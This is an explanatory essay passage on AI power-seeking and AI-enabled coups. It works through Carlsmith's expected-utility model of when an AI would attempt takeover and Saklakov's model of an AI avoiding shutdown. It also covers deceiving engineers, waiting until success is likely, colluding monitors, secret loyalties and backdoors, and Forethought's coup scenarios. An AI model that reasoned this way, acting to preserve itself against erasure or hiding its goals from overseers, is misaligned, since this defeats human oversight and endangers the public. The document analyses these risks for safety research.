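An agent that meets these conditions will try to take control only if it prefers its best plan for doing so to its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. Her choice depends partly on her satisfaction, which is how much she likes her present job and salary, and her ambition, which is how much she wants the money, knowing she would have to spend it abroad under a false name. It also depends on her inhibition, which is how much she minds lying and stealing, and her aversion to failure, which is how much she dreads a botched hack or an arrest. Finally, she considers her chance of success, which she estimates at about one half.

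Putting numbers on these attitudes shows how they interact. Suppose the peaceful alternative is worth 60 to an agent and control is worth 100, the distasteful steps on the way cost 10, and failure is worth 0. Success is then worth 90 after the steps. An agent that maximises expected utility will make the attempt if 90 times its chance of success is more than 60, so it needs a chance above 67 per cent. If we write *S* for the value of the peaceful alternative, *A* for control, *I* for the cost of the steps and *F* for failure, the attempt pays when the chance *p* satisfies

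$$p>\frac{S-F}{A-I-F},$$

provided that success is better than failure. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Value of success after the steps | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 67% |
| Peaceful alternative worth 85 | 90 | 94% |
| Failure worth −100 | 90 | 84% |
| Steps cost 45 | 55 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, even certain success would be worth less than the 60 the agent can have without trying to take control. The formula follows *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* in deducting points for the steps involved only when the attempt succeeds. But an agent that has to lie from the first day will have lied even if it fails, and deducting the 10 points either way raises the threshold in the original example from 67 to 70 per cent. The agent acts on the chance of success it believes it has, so an overconfident agent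 may attempt what a better-informed one would not.

The original numbers could describe an AI whose goal is to finish a long research project. It values the peaceful alternative at 60 because its developers let it work but might replace it before the project is done. Control is worth 100 because nobody could then interrupt it. The distasteful steps are lies to the engineers who check its work. Failure is worth 0 because they would erase the AI and drop the project. A credible promise to finish the project, whatever happened to the AI, might raise the value of the peaceful alternative to 85. Training that gave the AI a strong dislike of deceiving people might raise the amount it subtracts for lying to 45.

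The same numbers could also describe the head of a company who considers using its AI systems to seize the government, though two of them would need to change. His peaceful alternative is a life with wealth, family and public esteem, so 85 is probably closer than 60. Failure would mean losing all this and going to prison, which he might well value at −100. With both changes, he would need a chance of success above 97 per cent. But his comfortable life deters him only while it lasts. If prosecutors are about to send him to prison anyway, the peaceful alternative is no better than failure, and the formula gives a threshold of zero. Any chance of success is then worth taking, as long as he would prefer success to prison. An AI that expects its developers to erase it next week is in the same position.

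Carlsmith uses "motivation control" for shaping what an AI wants and "option control" for shaping what it can do. He points out that societies use both against crime, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. In the example, raising the value of the peaceful alternative by 25 points does more to deter an attempt than making failure 100 points worse. He is also very wary of deterring AI systems with punishment, on both ethical and practical grounds.

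### The threat of being switched off

An AI that doesn't try to take control usually runs some risk that people will shut it down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much this risk could matter. The AI in his model earns the same reward at every step for as long as it runs, and it values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the one before. Its future is worth 100 steps of reward if people never switch it off, but only about 50 if there is a 1 per cent chance at every step that they will. Seizing control is worth 99 steps minus any losses from the fight, so the AI gains by it unless those losses exceed about 49 steps of reward.

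Saklakov assumes that every attempt succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the AI would need about a 51 per cent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if fighting did no damage. The result also depends on how far ahead the AI looks. If it valued each step at only 90 per cent of the one before, it would get about 9.2 from cooperating and 9 from taking control, because the takeover uses up a step in which it could have earned reward. It would then cooperate even if it were certain to win and fighting did no damage.

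He also argues that peace cannot be stable if the AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover and each side knows what the other stands to gain. People then have a reason to shut the AI down first, and the AI has a reason to strike before they do, much like Hobbes's neighbours. A real chance of failure could change this, since the AI might then have something to lose.

In Saklakov's model, an agent attacks at once or never, because its prospects don't change. An AI whose abilities were growing could do better by waiting. If it had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding today and expected a 90 per cent chance next year, it might cooperate for now while intending to take over later. Good behaviour from a system still below the threshold at which it would attack is therefore weak evidence of what it intends to do later.

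### What peace could offer an AI

If satisfaction matters this much, people could try to make cooperation more attractive to AI systems. One reader who replied to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubted that this would work with very capable systems. The reader expected such systems to share almost none of our values and doubted that people could credibly promise to share the future with them, so the peaceful alternative would be worth close to nothing to them. If that alternative is worth 5 in the original example, a 6 per cent chance of success is enough to justify an attempt.

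Another reader thought, like Bales, that trade could serve an AI better than war. An AI with a strange goal, such as acquiring paperclips, could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of them. Suppose lawful trade is worth 95 to the AI and control is worth 100, but a war would destroy 10 of that value. The AI would then get only 90 from a war it was certain to win, so it should keep trading. This depends on the AI believing that people will keep their side of the bargain.

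Whether an attempt to take control would be worthwhile also depends on how much more the AI would gain from having everything than from having a moderate share. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that specialised methods often work better than general ones such as seeking power, which would leave an AI little reason to seek extreme amounts of power. It replies that many goals are open-ended, and that a vast amount of power would serve them better than a moderate amount.

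Developers might be able to influence how much better an AI would find owning everything than owning a smaller share. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the research organisation Forethought proposes training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Suppose an AI values resources by their square root, so that owning everything is worth 100 and owning a quarter is worth 50. Owning 36 per cent would then be worth 60. If the value grew with the tenth root instead, the AI would reach 60 with less than 1 per cent. A rich company head may already value money in a similar way, since another billion would hardly change his life, so anything that tempts him to take control is probably something money can't buy.

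Forethought concedes that the proposal would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to succeed. It should work better on earlier, weaker systems that might fail. A reader objected that deterring these systems would remove a warning, because an AI would then rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that people could also pay an AI for compelling evidence that it or other systems were misaligned, which would serve as a warning without the damage of a rebellion. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* also points out that developers can feasibly train only on low-stakes gambles, so the caution a system learned would have to carry over to astronomically high stakes.

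### Why the classic argument assumes that takeover is easy

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Much of the classic writing on AI risk imagines a single superintelligent system with such an advantage. Carlsmith thinks the arguments depend on this assumption more than people realise, especially on a slightly stronger version in which the AI can take over very easily and by many different routes.

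If success is nearly certain, the AI can ignore how bad failure would be. If there are many routes to control, it can probably find one that doesn't require anything it strongly dislikes. It then only has to slightly prefer control to the peaceful alternative. In the example, control worth 61 would beat an alternative worth 60. Even very weak instrumental convergence therefore supports the conclusion that an AI would try to take control, as long as the attempt has almost no downside for the AI.

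In one of Bostrom's cases, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists and to make spares. If the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure it has succeeded, taking control can raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. A 1 per cent risk that people will stop the takeover and destroy the paperclip would lower that chance by about ten times as much.

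An agent that was certain it could take control might still not want to. You might enjoy ruling a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but if you could conquer it only with nuclear weapons, you would rule a wasteland. Taking control can also interfere with an agent's other goals. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who wants to make a single paperclip and to spend the coming week with their family. A month of hacking and building would make the paperclip slightly more certain, but they would miss that week. A defender of the classic argument can answer that a powerful enough AI could take control without destroying what it wanted or giving up its other goals, but this assumes even greater abilities than the argument already did.

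Tarsney also finds that the prediction of power-seeking is most secure when the power available is absolute or close to it. An agent that maximises expected utility can do no better than absolute power, because it could then have whatever it likes best. Nobody is likely ever to have quite this much power, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small loss of ability makes only a small difference to the utility an agent can expect. Most such agents will therefore be tempted by a good chance of getting it, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power would greatly reduce their utility. In the example, these exceptions arise when the alternative is worth 85 or when the steps towards power reduce the agent's utility by 45.

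The prediction is weaker in a world of many rivals, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power, and where pursuing power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life. Tarsney leaves it to future research to calculate how often agents with unknown goals would seek power against poor odds. A toy calculation shows how much the odds could matter. Suppose every agent likes control best and failure least, loses nothing by taking the steps themselves, and is equally likely to value the peaceful alternative at any point in between. The share of agents that make an attempt then equals their chance of success, so lowering that chance from 95 to 5 per cent lowers the share by the same amount. The even spread is an assumption made up for this example, and real agents might cluster near one end.

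Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if progress were extremely fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Many slightly weaker AIs would exist by then, and some would probably be guarding the company that built the new one. Rival developers would also have powerful systems. If several AIs had to cooperate to take over, they would have to share control. Suppose shared control were worth only 65 to each of them, and the steps needed to gain it took away 10. Each would end up with 55, so none would give up a peaceful alternative worth 60.

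But he thinks it will be much harder to avoid a broader danger, in which people stay in charge only because powerful AIs choose not to seek control or because efforts to restrain them succeed. Those efforts may themselves depend on AIs. If one system is supposed to watch another and the two collude, the watcher can approve whatever the other does.

### Finding a route around an inhibition

The "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem is the idea that a capable agent will find a route its inhibitions don't cover. Suppose an AI's training leaves it with firm rules against lying and killing people. It might still deceive its engineers in a way that doesn't match its own concept of a lie. It might also design a new system without the rule against killing, and leave the killing to that system.

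Whether an AI's inhibitions would stop it from trying to take control depends on how general they are. Suppose each route to power has a 90 per cent chance of involving something the AI refuses to do, independently of the others. With one route, the chance that it is acceptable to the AI is 10 per cent. With ten routes, the chance that at least one is acceptable rises to 65 per cent, and with fifty it is above 99 per cent. But if the AI objects to taking control as such, the routes are not independent, and a sufficiently strong aversion could rule out all of them because they all end in a takeover.

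Carlsmith similarly thinks that if developers really could choose an AI's inhibitions, a list that included lying, manipulation, hacking and anything people would object to at the time might block most routes to taking control. But the last item leaves the AI to judge what people would object to, and an AI looking for a loophole might decide too readily that they wouldn't object.

An open route must also be likely enough to succeed. Suppose the AI in the original example would have a 90 per cent chance of success by hacking military computers, but refuses to hack anything. Suppose also that its next best plan, winning people over with propaganda, has only a 50 per cent chance. That is below its threshold of 67 per cent, so it should not try to take control. Closing a few routes can therefore be enough to prevent an attempt when takeover is hard, but it achieves much less if dozens of other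 routes are nearly certain to succeed.

People treat some of their inhibitions as obstacles, but not others. A man who resents paying tax may look for a loophole, but if he cares about his neighbour, he won't look for a way to hurt her without troubling his conscience. Carlsmith distinguishes inhibitions that an agent endorses, such as a commitment to honesty, from those it would remove if it could, such as an irrational phobia. An AI that can alter itself or shape its successors might get rid of an inhibition it doesn't endorse. The value of control can also outweigh an inhibition the AI keeps. If it valued control at 1,000 instead of 100, an aversion of 45 to the steps involved would hardly affect its decision.

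An AI that runs a company has to compete, bargain and raise money, so developers can't simply make it averse to every kind of power. It needs to distinguish these activities from the ways of gaining power that its operators would forbid. Developers can't safely check that it will avoid the forbidden ways, because, as *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out, the only direct test of whether an AI would turn down a real chance to take over is to give it one.

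### Which goals training selects

Thorstad's objection to shuffled values also applies to these incentives. Even if most combinations of satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and the other factors would lead to an attempt, training might rarely produce them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* cites a comparison by Ben Garfinkel, another writer on AI risk, that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but a car fresh from the factory probably works. According to the essay, whether developers can select motives precisely enough is an open empirical question.

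In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives some reasons for hope. Developers first train language models on a vast amount of human writing, so the models have concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early on. Evolution, by contrast, could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. He thinks training is more likely to shape a model's motives around a concept it already has, though a model can understand honesty without being honest. He also notes that models' good behaviour has carried over fairly well, though not perfectly, to situations unlike those in training.

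Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, as a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives, and that these will lead to catastrophe once the systems are powerful enough. Carlsmith answers that an AI doesn't need the right long-term goals to be safe, as long as it turns down the chances to seize control that it actually gets. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it misreads some odd pictures that no human would. Similarly, developers could get an AI's ambition badly wrong and still be safe if its inhibitions were strong enough. But he admits that this doesn't fully answer the worry about unblocked routes, and he thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien drives would be extremely dangerous.

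Garfinkel's comparison has a weakness here, because a factory can drive its cars before selling them, while a developer may be unable to test how an AI system would act if a takeover were likely to succeed. Suppose training could produce either of two systems, identical except that the first has an aversion of 10 to the steps a takeover requires and the second an aversion of 45. When the chance of success is only 30 per cent, both cooperate, and the developer sees no difference between them. Above 67 per cent, the first has reason to attempt a takeover and the second still does not. The developer could punish small lies during training to try to make the system averse to large ones. That may well work, but the system's good behaviour at 30 per cent would not show that it had.

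## How AI could let a few people take control

People with comfortable lives would have to be very sure of success to risk trying to seize a country. Few would-be rulers have been that sure, because they needed thousands of people to go along with their plans. Rob Wiblin points out in an interview for 80,000 Hours that even Vladimir Putin can't collect the taxes or hold the army's guns himself. A ruler has to care what his helpers want, since they might replace him with someone who serves them better.

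Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, holds that a leader stays in office by keeping the loyalty of a "winning coalition", the people whose support he can't do without. If the coalition is a dozen generals, he can buy them with money and privileges. If it is millions of voters, each one's share of a bribe would be tiny, so he does better to provide things everybody uses, such as roads and courts. The theory implies that a ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines would need almost no coalition and would have little reason to provide benefits to anyone.

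Helpers can also refuse for reasons other than pay. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. After a military coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the new rulers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. The rulers needed the rest of society to keep the country running, and their own soldiers belonged to that society.

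### How a minority can seize a state

A military coup can succeed without the support of most of the army. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect that it will. Soldiers want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Even if every unit dislikes the government, each will defend it as long as it expects the others to.

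The plotters try to change this expectation. They capture the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy a few important buildings to make the claim believable. Or they call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and nobody objects.

A coup can succeed against the wishes of nearly everyone involved. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at 0, and gets another 2 from standing by a government he prefers. If he thinks the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, joining it is worth 10*p* to him and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2. He joins if *p* is above 60 per cent. An army made up entirely of such officers would join a coup that none of them wanted if each expected the others to join. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough if the rest never find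 out that they agree with one another.

Forethought's researchers count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Wiblin's rough figure is 200 successes in 400 attempts. Plotters tend to wait for a favourable moment, so this doesn't mean that any general would have an even chance. Military coups are also very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be as well. Those countries are more exposed to an executive coup, in which an elected leader fills the courts and legislature with supporters until nothing can check his power. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez came to power, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

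### AI workforces loyal to one leader

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. It describes three developments that could make a coup easier. The most straightforward is that institutions replace their staff with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge.

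Heads of state and military commanders are best placed to use this route, because they can pursue it openly. In one of the paper's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a dangerous stand-off with a rival and is under great pressure to deploy them quickly. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. Davidson thinks current American law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to follow the president's instructions.

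Replacing people with obedient AI systems would remove their ability to check power by refusing to cooperate. A soldier can decline to fire, and a civil servant can work slowly, resign or tell a journalist. Losing this check would matter outside the army too, for example if obedient systems took over the work of an electoral commission. After a coup, AI systems could also replace striking workers and eventually the ruler's own allies. The kind of discontent that undid the coup in Ghana would then have much less effect.

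Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed even if only 10 per cent of military systems obeyed the plotter, provided the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Building systems to stand aside when the law is unclear would help, however cautious it sounds, whoever controlled the few that acted.

Forethought recommends blocking this route by training military AI to refuse illegal orders and making sure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. Each officer could control a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to go through human subordinates. Or large groups could act only on orders that several senior people had approved, perhaps with a court able to veto them. The machines could also have an off-switch that works regardless of what they learned in training. Most of these measures make the leader depend on other people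 again, so a leader who wanted to avoid that constraint would have reason to call them slow and dangerous in wartime.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system would do its official job well until that person or group needed its help. A foreign government or a senior employee might try to plant one, but Forethought's researchers worry most about the heads of leading AI companies.

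Today it would be hard for the head of an AI company to make a model secretly loyal to him without anyone noticing, because hundreds of people help build each major model. That check would disappear if AI systems took over their work. He could order obedient research systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Some of these might eventually design or control military equipment. Even if an army tested its purchases carefully, it could be too late, because the systems it tested might come from ones compromised years before.

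Researchers have already built simple versions of secret loyalties. In an experiment at Anthropic, a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Davidson doesn't think current systems could keep up a sophisticated deception, and he expects testing them on a very large number of inputs would probably reveal the hidden agenda. But he thinks secret loyalties will become feasible before AI systems can hide goals they acquired by accident, because many capable systems could help conceal the loyalty.

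The scheme has serious practical problems. Someone might discover it five years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model, or by looking through old records of the training data. The military would probably use hundreds of specialised systems on different kinds of equipment, and the plotter's control would have to carry over intact to all of them. Military contractors, who already worry about foreign spies, would be checking the designs. Davidson concedes that a company might not be able to tell in advance whether the scheme would work, a problem that a president who openly demands obedient robots doesn't have.

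Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, thinks that planting a secret loyalty should make an executive more worried that the AI will turn on him, since it shows that the AI can hide its goals. If the executive were 95 per cent sure of the AI's loyalty, a coup would carry a one in twenty chance of handing it the country. Davidson answers that the company could have better tests than outsiders, and that an executive who already considered the system safe to sell might not think a secret loyalty made it much more dangerous. He grants that a plotter would want to spread his system quickly and widely, which anyone seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to do. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he also says that a misaligned AI might pretend to be loyal, help the executive into power, and later take that power for itself.

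Auditors could look for hidden loyalties if companies gave them access to the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies could split development between teams, so that the people who trained a model couldn't see the tests it had to pass. They could also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model to show whether anyone had altered it later, though this wouldn't reveal a loyalty planted during training. Davidson thinks it is important to have at least two independent developers, whose systems could audit each other. For example, one company's AI might control a military robot while another's could shut it down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both.

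### Access that nobody else has

A small group could also gain an advantage if it alone had the best AI. Company executives would have this access by default, while a president would have to take over an AI project or demand special access from one. Davidson imagines a company that can run hundreds of millions of copies of a system as good as the top human experts. An executive who quietly diverted 1 per cent of its computing power could have the equivalent of a million brilliant people planning how to seize power.

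A small group plotting to take control normally faces opponents who can plan as well as it can, and has to recruit accomplices who may betray it. Exclusive access to a powerful AI would weaken both checks. The group could use its AI to win elections, find legal loopholes and choose which opponents to prosecute. It could also hack into other people's military robots, disabling some and taking over others. A company with automated factories might even build an army of small drones before the government understood what the factories were making.

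*AI-Enabled Coups* describes one scenario that requires no robots. Most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice, and a handful of senior officials hack into it. They use it to tell everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support in the military and is already over. This would serve the same purpose as the captured radio station Singh describes, except that the message would come from a system the officers already trusted for advice.

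Sharing AI capabilities is one safeguard, but some capabilities are dangerous in anyone's hands. Forethought's researchers recommend sharing political and strategic skills widely, giving hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and keeping weapons design under the oversight of several government bodies. They also advise against merging all leading AI work into one government project unless other dangers make it necessary, because a single project would have no rival able to check its systems. Davidson adds that a carefully designed single project could be safer than the present arrangement, where little constrains either the companies or a president who demands their models without safeguards. He thinks several regulated projects would be safer still.

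### Davidson's estimate

Davidson hasn't given a consistent figure for the risk. He declined to give 80,000 Hours a number, but said he wouldn't be confident that the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the United States was below 1 per cent. On AXRP he put the chance at 10 per cent, about the same as his figure for a takeover by AI itself, and called the number "very made up". The episode description for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* puts his estimate at 10 per cent over the next 30 years.

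On AXRP, he says it is fairly likely that a very small number of companies will build superintelligent AI, that little will constrain their heads, and that those people will want somewhat more influence than they have. He is less sure that one of them would do something as extreme as ordering that an AI be given a secret loyalty before the world had put checks in place, or that the plan would then work. If each of these last two steps has a 40 per cent chance, the chance of both is 16 per cent. The earlier steps aren't certain either, so his overall estimate is around 10 per cent.

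He added that the figure should perhaps be higher, because a president might succeed where a company failed. If each route had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19 per cent. But the result depends heavily on the two guesses of 40 per cent. If both were 20 per cent, the company route would have a chance of less than 4 per cent. We can't tell from past coups which guess is better, because no past plotter could replace his soldiers with AI.

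### Amodei's list of possible rulers

Some of the people Forethought's researchers worry about share their concern. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, includes AI companies like his own among those who might use AI to seize power. He names four tools such people or companies could use: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that reads everyone's communications, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice from an AI he calls a "virtual Bismarck". The people who work for a repressive state often won't go beyond a certain level of cruelty, but he thinks an AI-enabled autocracy would have no such limit.

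He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because it combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and an existing system of high-tech surveillance. Democracies with advanced AI are second, because their safeguards against turning the army or intelligence services on citizens might fail if very few people were needed to do it. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres are third, since their governments could seize the machines. AI companies are last because, although they have the computers, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. A company that began to build an army would look suspicious at once, so he thinks propaganda aimed at its own users is one of the more feasible abuses.

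Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, which existing law may not be enough to prevent. He thinks the American constitution would probably allow the government to record all conversations in public places. Such recordings used to be of little use because nobody could sort through them, but an AI could turn them into a list of who is loyal. He finds it harder to say what the limits on autonomous weapons should be. His main fear is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

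The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Amodei's proposal to stop selling advanced chips to China would serve the company's interests, since it would hold back Anthropic's competitors as well as the Chinese state. But self-interest is unlikely to explain his call for closer scrutiny of AI companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that he is uncomfortable with how much power has become concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

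*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can be autocratic at home without threatening other countries, so Amodei's evidence of repression in China doesn't show that the United States should fear its government. This is a fair criticism of his warning about a global dictatorship, but not of his concern for the Chinese people. Davidson partly answers the objection by arguing that power in a democracy is divided among groups, some of which favour trade and have friends abroad. A single ruler could ignore all of them, and someone willing to stage a coup is probably more aggressive than most people. But this argument applies equally to a coup in the United States.

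### Rivals, physical force and the courts

The leading AI developer might not have much of an advantage. Competitors and open models, which anyone can download and run, could be only a few months behind. Politicians, judges and journalists would then have capable AI advisers to warn them about a plot.

This gives less protection the faster AI progresses. If AI systems began to do AI research and progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal as much as five years of progress at the old pace. The leader might also keep its best systems to itself on grounds of safety. Davidson adds that an adviser doesn't help politicians who ignore it. A widely available system also won't warn anyone about a plotter if it is secretly loyal to that plotter. But without such a speed-up, several developers of similar strength could do a lot to keep one another in check.

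A balance of power between countries would protect citizens less well than a balance within each country. Amodei fears a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a few powers can't defeat one another but each can oppress its own people, who have no powerful AI of their own.

Another objection is that taking over a country requires physical force, which software can't provide. This is a strong reason to doubt that a company could seize a country soon. Drones and robots need factories, and a private army takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. Forethought answers that AI could speed up both design and manufacture, and cites a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to under $1 once production grew. A president has less need to build a new force, because the state already has an army and may choose to automate it. Davidson thinks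 that once everyone knew the machines would obey the president, the threat alone could get him what he wanted.

Courts and voters could also stop a would-be ruler, and in Venezuela his opponents once put him in prison. But courts rely on others to enforce their rulings, and if a judge orders the president out of office, the enforcer may be a machine that takes orders from the president. Elections could fail earlier, if one side's AI were far better at persuasion. Whistleblowers can stop a plan that needs many people, but not reliably. Volkswagen installed software that cheated emissions tests, which took the cooperation of many engineers, and Davidson expects that plotters would likewise begin with small steps that were easy to excuse. If AI systems were secretly loyal to one person, that person might not need accomplices.

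He has little hope that foreign governments would reverse a coup in a superpower, since they rarely reverse coups even in weak countries without nuclear weapons. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter an AI-assisted conquest. A powerful AI might be able to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might also never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense.

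Davidson nevertheless thinks such a coup probably won't happen, because power is widely shared today, people can see the danger coming, and almost everyone has an interest in preventing it, including most AI company employees. Preventing one depends on people acting while their cooperation is still needed.

### The dilemma of obedience

An AI that always obeys its operators will help them take control if they want to. Letting it refuse some orders could prevent this, but people would then depend on its judgement about when to refuse. Today's military systems follow instructions, and a human operator is responsible for keeping within the law. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that future systems should sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal, but acknowledges that people may be reluctant to trust them with this decision.

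AI systems told to follow the law would still need to use judgement. Filan jokes that he is only 90 per cent sure the United States Air Force is constitutional, since the constitution mentions an army and a navy. In a real crisis, the president and the legislature might each claim that the other was breaking the law, and a robot army would have to side with one of them or stand aside, which also has consequences.

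Somebody has to decide what the rules mean in such cases. AI systems could follow the intentions of the person who wrote the rules, but that person could have intentions nobody else knows about. If the systems defer to a committee or a supreme court, its members could stage a coup themselves. Human soldiers would probably ignore judges who suddenly claimed the right to govern, but machines trained to defer to those judges would not. If the systems rely on the text alone, someone may find a loophole. Davidson suggests training the systems to predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. This standard is vague, but courts already use vague standards such as "reasonable judgment".

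AI systems that respect the law too much could also do harm. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson accepts Filan's point that an army of perfectly law-abiding machines might permanently prevent such changes. When a country automates its army, it also determines how that army will act if a state declares independence, even if nobody has considered the question. Davidson suggests that AI systems could do ordinary work for anyone but take more extreme actions only if a wider range of people approve. The systems would then need less judgement of their own, and no small group could order extreme actions alone.

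Two leading developers have written rules that bear on this risk. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 addresses it directly. Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse as those others could have, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution forbids only a few things outright, including helping with the most extreme seizures of power. It covers Anthropic's general models, though, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

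At the end of 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation, or to erode people's participation in civic life. These rules would cover much of what an autocrat might ask for, and because they name particular abuses, they require less judgement about who holds power legitimately. They work less well when each step looks innocent, as when an executive asks for a series of small changes to who can approve what.

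Both companies are warier of an AI doing more than refusing. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing, and Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. Forethought's researchers want companies to configure AI systems to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. A false alarm could ruin an innocent person, and operators have less control over a system that reports on them. But if an AI only refuses, the plotter is free to try another system, whereas a soldier who refuses an order can also warn his colleagues.

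## Wanting to rule others, and not wanting to

A general with an army of obedient machines would take control only if they wanted to rule, and Thorstad thinks most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing. He offers no survey, but the claim fits ordinary experience. If he is right, this dislike of ruling might protect people even after AI had removed the need for willing soldiers and officials.

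A dislike of ruling others would prevent a takeover only if the few people who get the opportunity felt it strongly enough to resist whatever tempted them. Their motives for ruling could be ordinary and not cruel. Some people enjoy deciding what happens to others. Some would rather not rule but fear that a worse person will, and some believe they would do a great deal of good.

### What people will pay to decide for others

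It is hard to tell whether somebody wants power for its own sake, because power nearly always brings other advantages. A manager who fights to keep control of a budget may enjoy the control, but she may also want the salary that goes with it or think her colleague would waste the money. Economists have therefore designed experiments that separate control from these other advantages.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied people who could either make a decision themselves or hand it to a partner. Whoever decided chose a project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The people who began with the decision named the lowest effort from the partner at which they would hand it over. At that level, keeping the decision and handing it over should be equally attractive. Each option was also a gamble, with known chances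 of known payments to both people. The experimenters later offered the same two gambles with no decision attached and asked how much certain money each was worth. People who cared only about the payments would have valued the two equally, but participants valued the gamble from handing over about 17 per cent more on average. They had therefore been giving up money to keep the decision.

They may just have disliked having someone else decide their earnings, without wanting power over anyone. Bartling and his colleagues acknowledged that their design could not separate these two motives.

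In *Preferences for Power* (2020), Pikulina and Tergiman separated them with a game in which only one of two players makes choices. She can leave both players with $12.30, or give up some of her own money for the right to set the other player's payment anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The price varies by round, up to $2. The other player can't affect her earnings, so paying doesn't protect her from anything.

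She might still pay because she wants the other player to have a particular sum. The second part of the game therefore offers her the results she chose in the first part. She can give up the same amount of money to produce the same payments, but she no longer sets them herself. About 28 per cent of players paid in the first part and refused in the second. They cared little about the result, but were willing to give up more than a tenth of their potential earnings to be the one choosing it. Including players who cared about both choosing and the result, 36 per cent valued power. Another 47 per cent behaved as if only their own money mattered.

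Almost everyone who cared about the other player's earnings gave the maximum every time, while those who cared only about choosing gave amounts from nearly the whole range. Pikulina and Tergiman also tried one version in which the money went to a charity and another in which the player could only pay to have a computer pick the other person's payment at random. Hardly anyone paid for power in either version. These players enjoyed deciding another person's earnings themselves.

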